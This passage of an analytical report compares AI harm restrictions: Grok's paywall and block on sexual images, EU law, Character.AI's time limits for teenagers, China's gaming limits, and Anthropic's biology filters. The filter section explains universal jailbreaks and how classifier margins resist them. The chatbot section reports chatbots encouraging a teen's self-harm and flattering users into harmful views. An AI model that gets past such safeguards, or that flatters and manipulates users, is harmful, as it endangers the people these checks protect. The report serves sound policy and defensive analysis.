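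The paywall could have been most useful against repeat requesters, because a banned user has to buy another subscription to return. But they accounted for a substantial share of the cases throughout the five weeks. If X could trace them, it apparently didn't act quickly enough to stop them.

### Why the figures do not give a before and after

The studies behind the 65 percent and 3 percent figures for harmful images counted different things, so the difference between the figures does not measure the effect of the two restrictions.

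| Who counted | When | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Published in early January | Over 20,000 images | People in "minimal attire" | Over 50% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 9 | 20,000 images | Anyone in a sexual position or revealing clothing | 65% |
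| Oh | 24 hours in early January | The Grok account's images | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% |

The Center's total includes pictures of invented women in swimsuits, which the last row excludes. The first four rows also differ widely from one another, although they all cover roughly the same two weeks.

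Fontana and colleagues began collecting data after both restrictions were in force, so they have no earlier figure of their own and do not say whether the abuse rose or fell. The missing images are a smaller problem, because even if all 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared were abusive, the abusive share would be under 6 percent. That is far enough below the January figures that the share probably did fall. Some of the fall might have happened without any restriction, since crazes fade by themselves.

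The harmful share alone also doesn't show how many harmful images were made, because that number depends on the total number of images too. The paywall mainly affected the total, and the block mainly affected the harmful share. To separate their effects, X would have to publish daily totals and use the same definition of "harmful" for images made before January 8, during the six days between the restrictions, and after the block.

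### Displacement to Grok's app and website

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The app did not require a subscription when the paywall began. Futurism, citing Wired, reported that the website was still producing extremely graphic material for free, some of it apparently showing children. The app could still undress real people after the January 14 block, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

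Nobody outside the company can measure how many users moved to the app and website, because requests there are private. The move could have reduced or increased harm. A picture made in private does not automatically appear under the victim's post, and its maker has to publish it separately. But the material was more explicit, and researchers could no longer count it.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of publicly accessible sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website.

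Grok's developer controlled the app and website and could have applied the same filter there on the same day, whereas Mexico City could not stop drivers from buying a second car.

### Investigations and the EU ban

Governments reacted before the company had finished changing its rules. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia a day later. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations that week. The European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

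That investigation was still open in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and suspects that Europe needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

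In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the paywall did not stop the images but "simply made that generation profitable", and that X misled the public in January about its new safeguards while the app and website stayed open (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported.

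After the outrage over Grok, EU lawmakers also agreed in May on a new ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies from offering AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers general systems like Grok if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

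The regulation's list of possible safeguards includes both content filters and "usage restrictions", so it does not rule out a quantity limit. But safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood "in each specific case". A paywall alone would probably fail that test, because it reduces the number of requests without making each one less likely to succeed.

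For adults, the EU ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show neither, which probably include many of the bikini images from January. X's block is stricter on this point, and might stop a clothing shop from showing its swimwear on a model who had agreed. But the ban applies to any system on the EU market, including an app or website that X's block left out.

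Enforcement will be harder against small sites than against X. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that about one in six women in the European Parliament had been depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, mostly on small and often offshore sites. They note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. On the day the EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect, the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these tools off their services. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported the same day that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online.

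## Time limits for minors on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character over many conversations. If it harms a child, the cause could be particular replies, the hours the child spends with it, or both. Character.AI, a popular companion service, first tried stricter content rules for teenagers. In October 2025 it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and within a month it ended their chats altogether. California has since passed a law that combines time limits with content rules.

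### Character.AI's two-hour limit

Character.AI lets users create their own characters, so the company cannot know in advance what every character will write. In 2024 it launched a separate version for teenagers, with what Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls restricted chat features. The company also announced a notice for users who had been chatting for an hour.

The content rules had gaps. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The character had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

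Several families have sued Character.AI. The first suit came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide minutes after exchanging messages with one of its chatbots. In a later case from Texas, parents had tried to limit the time their 17-year-old son spent with a chatbot. The suit alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to the limits. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the boy, who is autistic, had withdrawn from his family and lost about 20 pounds. If the allegations are true, limiting his time with the chatbot did not make its replies safer.

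On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could chat with its characters for at most two hours a day. The company said it would lower the limit over the following weeks and end open-ended chat for these users by November 25. They would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company acted on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Nolan reports that it cited regulators' questions about the content teenagers might encounter. Those questions are a reason to change the chatbots' replies or to remove teenagers from the service, but they don't explain why two hours would be safe and three would not. The two-hour limit makes more sense as a way to prepare teenagers for the end of their chats.

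Little is known about how those teenagers fared afterwards. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. According to its December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, a buyer won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

### The risk of stopping suddenly

Ending the chats also carried a risk. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that some teenagers might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said some suicidal behavior had been associated with abrupt loss, and asked California's health department to alert parents. Setzer had become despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. She later saw this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief, though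 a single case cannot show how much the loss of access contributed.

Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teen safety, reduced the hours in advance, and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, thought that the time limits were better than an immediate ban but that a slower reduction would have been safer.

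The best speed for reducing a teenager's use depends on how the harm from continued use compares with the distress from each cut. As an invented example, suppose a teenager chats for four hours a day. Each hour of daily use does one unit of harm per week, and a cut of *x* hours causes 2*x*² units of distress, so doubling the size of a cut quadruples the distress.

| Way of stopping | Distress from cuts | Harm from continued use | Total |
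|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| One hour less each week, for four weeks | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Half an hour less each week, for eight weeks | 4 | 14 | 18 |

How quickly a company should reduce minors' access depends on how dangerous the chats are. If one more conversation could lead to a death, even a few weeks is too long. If the main problem is dependence, a gradual reduction is better, and heavier users need more time.

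A uniform daily limit imposes the largest sudden cut on the most attached users. On the first day of Character.AI's two-hour limit, a teenager who had been chatting for six hours a day lost four hours, while one who had been chatting for an hour lost nothing. A limit set as a share of each person's previous use would have avoided this, and the company presumably had the records to set one.

### Do longer hours cause the harm?

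A permanent two-hour daily limit is based on the assumption that harm rises fairly slowly during the first two hours of use and steeply after that. Microsoft saw a similar pattern in Bing, where bad replies appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions. The evidence for companion chatbots is much less specific. Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* presents California's bills as a response to the risk of prolonged interactions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis of one of those bills, notes that many studies point to chatbots' addictive nature but also call for more research.

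*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports one of the larger experiments, a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. Participants who used it for longer each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial does not show that the extra time caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat. The researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot (text or voice) and the kind of conversation.

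The effect of a time limit depends on whether chatting causes loneliness or loneliness causes chatting. Suppose lonely teenagers chat for three hours a day and others for one, and that chatting has no effect on loneliness. Heavy users will still be lonelier on average, but a two-hour limit will help none of them. The limit will make them worse off if chatting comforts them, and could help if chatting replaces time with friends. All three possibilities would produce the same correlation between chatting and loneliness.

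Some harm seems to occur after very little use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites research by Stanford computer scientists on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. In that research, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often, on average, than people's answers did. After one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced they had been right.

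Participants also trusted the flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them again. Flattery may therefore be part of the reason people spend long hours with chatbots. If so, developers could reduce both the harm per hour and the number of hours by making their chatbots less flattering, while a time limit would affect only the hours.

A two-hour daily limit is poorly suited to preventing dependence that builds up over months, because a teenager who uses the full two hours every day still spends about 60 hours a month with the chatbot.

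Character.AI's ban could have helped answer the question, because it cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers could have compared the two groups' sleep, loneliness and contact with friends before and after November 25. They would have needed the company's data and a survey that began before the ban.

### What China's gaming limits achieved

China has more experience with time limits for minors than any other country, though for video games rather than chatbots. From November 2019, companies had to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing at night. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

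In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the 2019 rule using records from Unity, whose software many game developers use. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion player profiles in China. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They later ran a similar comparison for the 2021 rule.

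| Rule and measure | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019: average play per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021: average play per week | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

After the 2019 rule, a profile was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. Zendle and colleagues think the rule was most likely ineffective, and do not conclude that it increased heavy play. They had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would matter in practice, and heavy play rose at least as much in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden.

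The main weakness is that the data contain no ages. The rule applied only to minors, and Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If 6.4 percent of the profiles in the Unity data belonged to minors, and minors played heavily as often as adults did, ending all heavy play by minors would have lowered the overall share only from 0.77 to 0.72 percent. The rise among adults could easily have hidden such a fall. The share of minors may have been higher before the rule, but ending their heavy play would have halved the total only if they had accounted for about half of it.

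The Unity data also come mainly from small developers. If large companies such as Tencent enforced the limits and small ones did not, some minors may have moved to the games in the sample. Others may have played on an adult's account. The study is therefore good evidence that heavy play did not fall across this part of the market, but weak evidence about whether children played less.

In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used a national survey with data on age to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the 2021 rule. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that the rule reduced the time minors in high school spent online by 56 minutes a day, or about a fifth. The share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. The fall in daily gaming was less certain.

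The two studies are compatible, because a large effect on a small group can disappear in an average over everyone. Wang's evidence is stronger on whether a time limit can change what minors do. However, Wang cites reports that about a third of minors got around the limit by using their parents' accounts. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reports that a government-run industry body declared gaming addiction among minors "basically resolved" because more than 75 percent of young gamers played for less than three hours a week. Wang gives the earlier figure as about 68 percent, so most were already below that level. About a quarter still played for three hours or more, although the rule allows only three hours in a normal week.

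Published accounts conflict on how the minors used the extra time. Wang's abstract reports no clear increase in study time, no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance, and some signs of lower mental well-being. The newsletter article *Screen time, test scores, and state control* is evidently wrong in reporting that Wang found more studying, higher test scores and no decline in health.

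Wang also examined the practice exam results of 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou. In the draft, Wang found no robust effect overall, but in academic schools and in areas where internet access was common, scores fell slightly among students who had recently turned 18 and so escaped the limit. The exam took place less than five months after the rule began, which may have been too soon for better habits to show. Barwick and Chen, who studied app use among Chinese college students, estimate that extending the three-hour limit to these students would raise their starting wages by 0.9 percent.

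A well-enforced limit can reduce the hours children spend on companion chatbots without necessarily improving their lives. A developer or government that judges the limit by time spent could call it a success even if the children became lonelier.

### Laws on time and laws on content

The first American state laws on AI companions required reminders. New York's took effect in November 2025, and California's followed two months later. In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules on human-like AI services that proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide.

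| Law | Rule on time | Rule on content | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Reminder every three hours that the companion is not human | Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | All users |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break | Suicide and self-harm protocol; measures against sexual content | The protocol covers all users; the other rules cover known minors |
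| California's Adam's Law, with most duties from July 2027 | Default time limits that only a parent can change | Crisis protocol; measures against self-harm, sexual, romantic and manipulative replies | Children, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users in crisis to a hotline or text line. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they made such referrals and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, suggests that simple keyword filters will not meet the evidence-based standard.

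An adult who sees a break reminder by mistake loses only a few seconds, and the reminder cannot cut off someone in a crisis. But a teenager can dismiss it, and those most attached to a chatbot are probably the most likely to do so. The three-hour interval also misses a lot of heavy use. A child who chats for two and a half hours before dinner and two and a half hours after might never see a reminder.

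Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119) on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors, including the reminder, with much more detailed ones. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

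The June version of the bill limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, which summarizes the bill as it passed, describes default time limits that only a parent can change. A parent, unlike a lawmaker, can see whether a child is practicing Spanish with a chatbot or has stopped seeing friends because of it, and can raise or lower the limit accordingly. Torney pointed out that many parents do not know their children use chatbots, and the default limit still applies to those families.

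A legal default might also reduce conflicts like the one in the Texas case, since the child could no longer blame the parents for the limit. But a default will not stop a child from using several services. In the June version, the two-hour limit applied to each chatbot, so a child using three could chat for six hours a day.

The content rules address the kinds of replies at issue in the lawsuits. Companies will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against replies that encourage self-harm, engage in romantic role-play, flatter a child excessively, or foster reliance on the chatbot and isolation from family and friends. The June version also covered replies that discouraged a child from taking a break or suggested that the child needed to return often. Such a content rule could also shorten conversations.

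Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, criticized the company's ban on teenagers for leaving in place the design features that create emotional dependence, which can also affect adults. A content rule can change those features for everyone, while a time limit for minors gives the company no reason to change them.

Content rules are much harder to enforce than a measurable limit such as two hours, because people will disagree about when praise becomes excessive. The bill's June version defined "excessively sycophantic" partly by whether the flattery was likely to impair the child's autonomy. A filter would have to predict that effect from text, and the model's own safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's requirements were too prescriptive and burdensome.

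Time limits can help by preventing very long conversations, where content rules are weakest. Bing's turn limit worked in much the same way as a one-hour limit per conversation. Adam's Law also turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, which should make it harder for a child to form a lasting attachment. But the June version defined memory so broadly that it seems to include notes like OpenAI's safety summaries. If a chatbot forgets everything after an hour, it may be less absorbing, but it may also be less able to recognize that a child is in danger.

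The time limit could cut off a child in a crisis, as a cap on ChatGPT conversations could, so a sensible design would let the conversation continue long enough to connect the child with help. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law requires that when there is a credible and imminent threat, the company either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

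### Age checks

Enforcing any limit for minors requires knowing who is a minor. TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* describes a model the company built to estimate age, partly from the characters a person chose to talk to. Character.AI used it on new and existing users, along with outside tools such as Persona, an identity verification service. If those methods were not enough, the company could ask for a facial scan or government identification, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Garcia called the plan meaningless unless the company explained how it would work.

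Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. An age model correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It finds 90,000 minors, misses 10,000, and flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone it flags. When adults greatly outnumber minors, they typically make up a large share of the users flagged, even if the model wrongly flags only a small percentage of them.

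Mistakenly flagging someone does little harm if flagged users only get a more careful chatbot, as with OpenAI's safeguards for suicidal users. If flagged users lose access, 45,000 adults must submit a face scan or an identity document to get it back. The 10,000 missed children are worse off under either system because they get the adult version with no time limit.

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies little reason to find out. Adam's Law instead requires companies to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. A company can easily apply a crisis protocol to everyone, but a time limit for everyone would also restrict adults. The time limits therefore give companies a stronger reason to check ages than most of the content rules do.

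For apps, the check will usually be an age signal from the phone's operating system, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. On the web, companies will probably have to follow regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026. These allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. A user's own statement of age is not enough.

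Companies can also avoid most of the law by excluding children. They must still check ages and publish how they do it, but they avoid the requirements for risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. For a small company, this may be much cheaper than building a version for children. Character.AI made the same choice before the law existed. Teenagers would lose access to a product that is harmful to some of them and useful to others, and those who wanted to keep chatting could look for a service that doesn't check ages.

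Many minors in China used a parent's account to play, even though players have to register with an official identity document. California's age signal has the same weakness, because a child who borrows a parent's phone will appear to be an adult.

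## Biology questions: narrow filters, a near-total block and a partial reopening

A time limit can reduce harm that builds up over hours of conversation, but in biology the main danger is that someone uses a model to help make a weapon, and a single success could do nearly all the harm. Anthropic treats this risk as a priority because the consequences would be severe and help from AI is becoming more plausible. It has relied on filters, which targeted a narrow set of weapons questions in 2025. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Two months later, it let Fable 5 answer most everyday biology questions.

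### Why a usage cap does little

Anthropic assumed in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that people without expertise would need "substantial and persistent guidance" to make and use a biological weapon. It expected this to mean dozens of questions over weeks or months, which is very little compared with ordinary use. A cap of 20 messages a day would not affect a project that took 60 questions over 60 days. A cap of three a week would stretch it to 20 weeks, but would also make the model nearly useless to everyone else.

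Even if a usage cap made an epidemic less likely, it would not make one smaller. Anthropic also acknowledged that a short exchange might be enough if someone could get a plan from the model and carry it out alone. In that case, a cap would help even less.

A very tight usage cap can support a filter by limiting how many times a user can try to get past it. But an account that keeps triggering the filter is easy to spot, and the developer can ban it without restricting other users.

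### The filters on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic introduced its first safeguards of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Filters checked requests and answers in real time and blocked information needed to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. More powerful classifiers, which could take longer because no user was waiting, searched past conversations for signs that someone had got around the filters. Anthropic let some customers use the model without the filters if their work required it, after checking by hand that each organization was legitimate, followed its policies and kept its systems secure.

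The company worried most about a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Suppose a project needs answers to 30 questions that a filter should block, and the filter catches only half of them. If the filter's errors were independent and nobody could repeat a question, the chance of getting all 30 answers would be about one in a billion. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works on most of the questions.

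Anthropic tested an earlier filter in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33. Successful answers usually contained less detail than an unrestricted model would give, although Anthropic thought this was largely because people moved on as soon as an answer passed. The filters on the released model were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so the company warned that they might be easier to get past.

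Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. After learning of a jailbreak, the company could use a language model to write many variations of it and retrain the filter on them. In one test, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

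With these measures in place, Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If the forecast was right, someone who needed steady help for months would usually be blocked. The company accepted that its protection was weaker against projects that needed only a little help.

### From written rules to a trained filter

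*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trains these filters. Developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes in ordinary language what the filter should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of each kind. The developers add translations and rewordings that imitate known attacks, and train the filter on the whole collection. To change what the filter blocks, they edit the rules, generate new examples and train it again.

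The harmless examples in a filter's training data are as important as the dangerous ones. If the word "virus" appeared only in questions about weapons, the filter would probably block a parent asking about a child's cold.

In automated tests of the 2025 system, the filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also blocked an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

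Those figures are now out of date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the system Anthropic introduced in early 2026 catches harmful requests more reliably and costs far less to run. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) explained why it is cheaper in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe screens every exchange using the main model's internal activity and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the probe passes on one exchange in twenty, the larger classifier costs a twentieth as much to run as it would if it checked them all. Developers can set the probe to flag exchanges very readily with little effect on users, because it does not refuse anything itself.

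The larger classifier reads the question and the answer together, since an answer that looks harmless alone can be dangerous in context. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. The error rate on graduate-level biology questions in the 2025 test suggests that this average is a poor guide to what biologists experience.

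### Fable 5's near-total block

Anthropic designed the 2025 filters mainly to stop people with basic scientific training. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was also worried about experts. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the underlying model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. It thought the model fell short of the level needed to help create novel weapons, but it was much less sure of this than with earlier models.

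Experts who want to misuse a model know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and the two often overlap. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 additional filters that flagged whole topics, including biology and chemistry. It initially sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and later switched to Opus 5. The older weapons filters remained in place. Anthropic has used them on all its recent frontier models, so a dangerous request sent to the weaker model probably still has to get past them.

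The new filters blocked almost all biology questions. The day after the launch, an Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. By the time the writer's article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

A filter this broad works much like a quantity limit of zero on one subject. It checks only whether a request concerns biology and, if so, blocks it whatever the user's purpose. This requires much less knowledge than a narrow filter does, because a biology question is far easier to recognize than a weapons project disguised as vaccine research. The filter is as likely to block harmless biology requests as harmful ones, but users keep full access to every other subject, which they would not under a cap on all use.

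Suppose 30,000 of the million requests in the earlier example concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. If a fallback preserves 80 percent of an answer's value, users lose 0.6 percent of the service's total value when every biology request goes to the weaker model. They would lose 3 percent if the service refused all those requests without a fallback. In the earlier example, they lost 0.5 percent with the accurate filter and 90 percent with a cap that stopped as many harmful requests.

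According to Anthropic, holding Fable 5 back until it had a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The replacement filter arrived 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate. The fallback to an older model strengthens the argument for releasing it without waiting, because biology users had roughly what they would have had during a delay, while everyone else got Fable 5. Some biology users would have noticed little difference anyway, since a dispute over cybersecurity took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks of that period.

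But Anthropic could also have released Fable 5 with a narrower filter. Whether that would have been too dangerous depends on how many disguised requests it would have missed and how much harm they could have caused.

### When a small chance of harm justifies a block

Suppose a developer could estimate *p*, the chance that answering a request leads to a harm of size *H*. Let *v* be the value a user loses if the developer blocks a harmless request. Answering brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*v* and an expected harm of *pH*. The developer should block the request when the expected harm is larger, which happens when

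*p* > *v*/(*H* + *v*)

Suppose a good answer is worth $5 and a harmful one does $50 million in damage (both figures are invented). Blocking a request is then justified if its chance of causing harm is above about 1 in 10 million. Almost every request above that threshold could still be harmless, so a filter is not necessarily too strict just because most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Falling back to a weaker model lowers the threshold because a mistaken block then loses less value. If the weaker model preserves 80 percent of an answer's value, *v* falls to $1 and the threshold to about 1 in 50 million. The developer can then justify a broader filter.

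That calculation assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no help. If it gives half as much help as the stronger one, switching models avoids only half of the expected harm, so the threshold for switching is 1 in 25 million. If it gives 80 percent as much help, the threshold returns to 1 in 10 million, the same as for refusal, so the fallback no longer justifies a broader filter. A good fallback therefore has to be much worse at helping attackers than at helping everyone else.

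When the weaker model gives an attacker half as much help, the best response to each request is as follows.

| Chance that the stronger model's answer leads to harm | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 25 million | Answer with the stronger model |
| Between 1 in 25 million and about 1 in 6 million | Answer with the weaker model |
| Above about 1 in 6 million | Refuse |

Anthropic's two sets of filters follow a similar pattern, but the topic filters send a request to a weaker model, while the older weapons filters block it.

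In practice, nobody can estimate such small chances for a single request. The size of the harm is just as uncertain. A serious epidemic could do far more than $50 million of damage, and at $50 billion the thresholds would be a thousand times lower. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify the expected damage from this kind of misuse. Instead, it set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone make a weapon and putting up significant obstacles to them.

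The rule still helps explain why a developer might block a question as innocent as "What is protein?" A filter cannot tell apart requests with the same score, so the relevant *p* is their average. Suppose a crude filter treats a million biology requests as equally risky. One of them belongs to a weapons project, and answering it has a 10 percent chance of causing the $50 million harm. The average chance is 1 in 10 million, well above the threshold of 1 in 50 million for a fallback that gives attackers no help. Sending all the requests to the weaker model costs users about $1 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm.

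If a better filter can identify 850,000 of those requests as plainly harmless, the developer can let them through. The cost to users then falls to about $150,000, and the protection stays the same. A broad filter can therefore be the right choice at launch and much too strict a few weeks later, even if the danger has not changed.

### The safety margin

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its examples came from cybersecurity, but it used the same approach in biology.

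Besides reducing false negatives, a margin protects against weak jailbreaks. For example, a filter might score requests from 0 to 100, with dangerous ones scoring 70 or more, and a jailbreak might lower any request's score by 20 points. If the filter blocks everything from 70 up, the jailbreak can get answers to requests that would otherwise score as high as 89. If the filter blocks everything from 50 up, the jailbreak works only for requests that would otherwise score below 70, none of which are dangerous. However, honest users lose access to everything between 50 and 69.

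The size of the margin should therefore depend on both how well the filter resists tricks and how well it recognizes ordinary requests. A developer that makes its filter harder to fool can use a smaller margin.

### The August update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training examples. They had then retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

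Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. If the new filter still catches all the research it targets, that research accounted for at most about 15 percent of the original fallbacks. The rest came from questions Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer.

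However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the same 85 percent figure to a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In that case, research could have been a larger share of the original fallbacks. Neither version shows how often the filter still makes mistakes. An 85 percent reduction would leave 13.5 percent of everyday health questions going to the weaker model if the launch filter caught 90 percent of them, or 7.5 percent if it caught half.

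It is also unclear whether the update let more harmful requests through. A smaller safety margin usually lets more through, but a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones may not. Anthropic's announcement describes some of both changes but gives no miss rates from before or after the update.

### What the block costs researchers

The update did little for professional biologists. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research, and AI researchers objected when they learned it would reroute biology and chemistry questions. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

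A fallback hurts biologists more than other users, because Opus 5 is less capable in biology, the ability they need most. A weaker model can probably explain a blood test almost as well as a stronger one.

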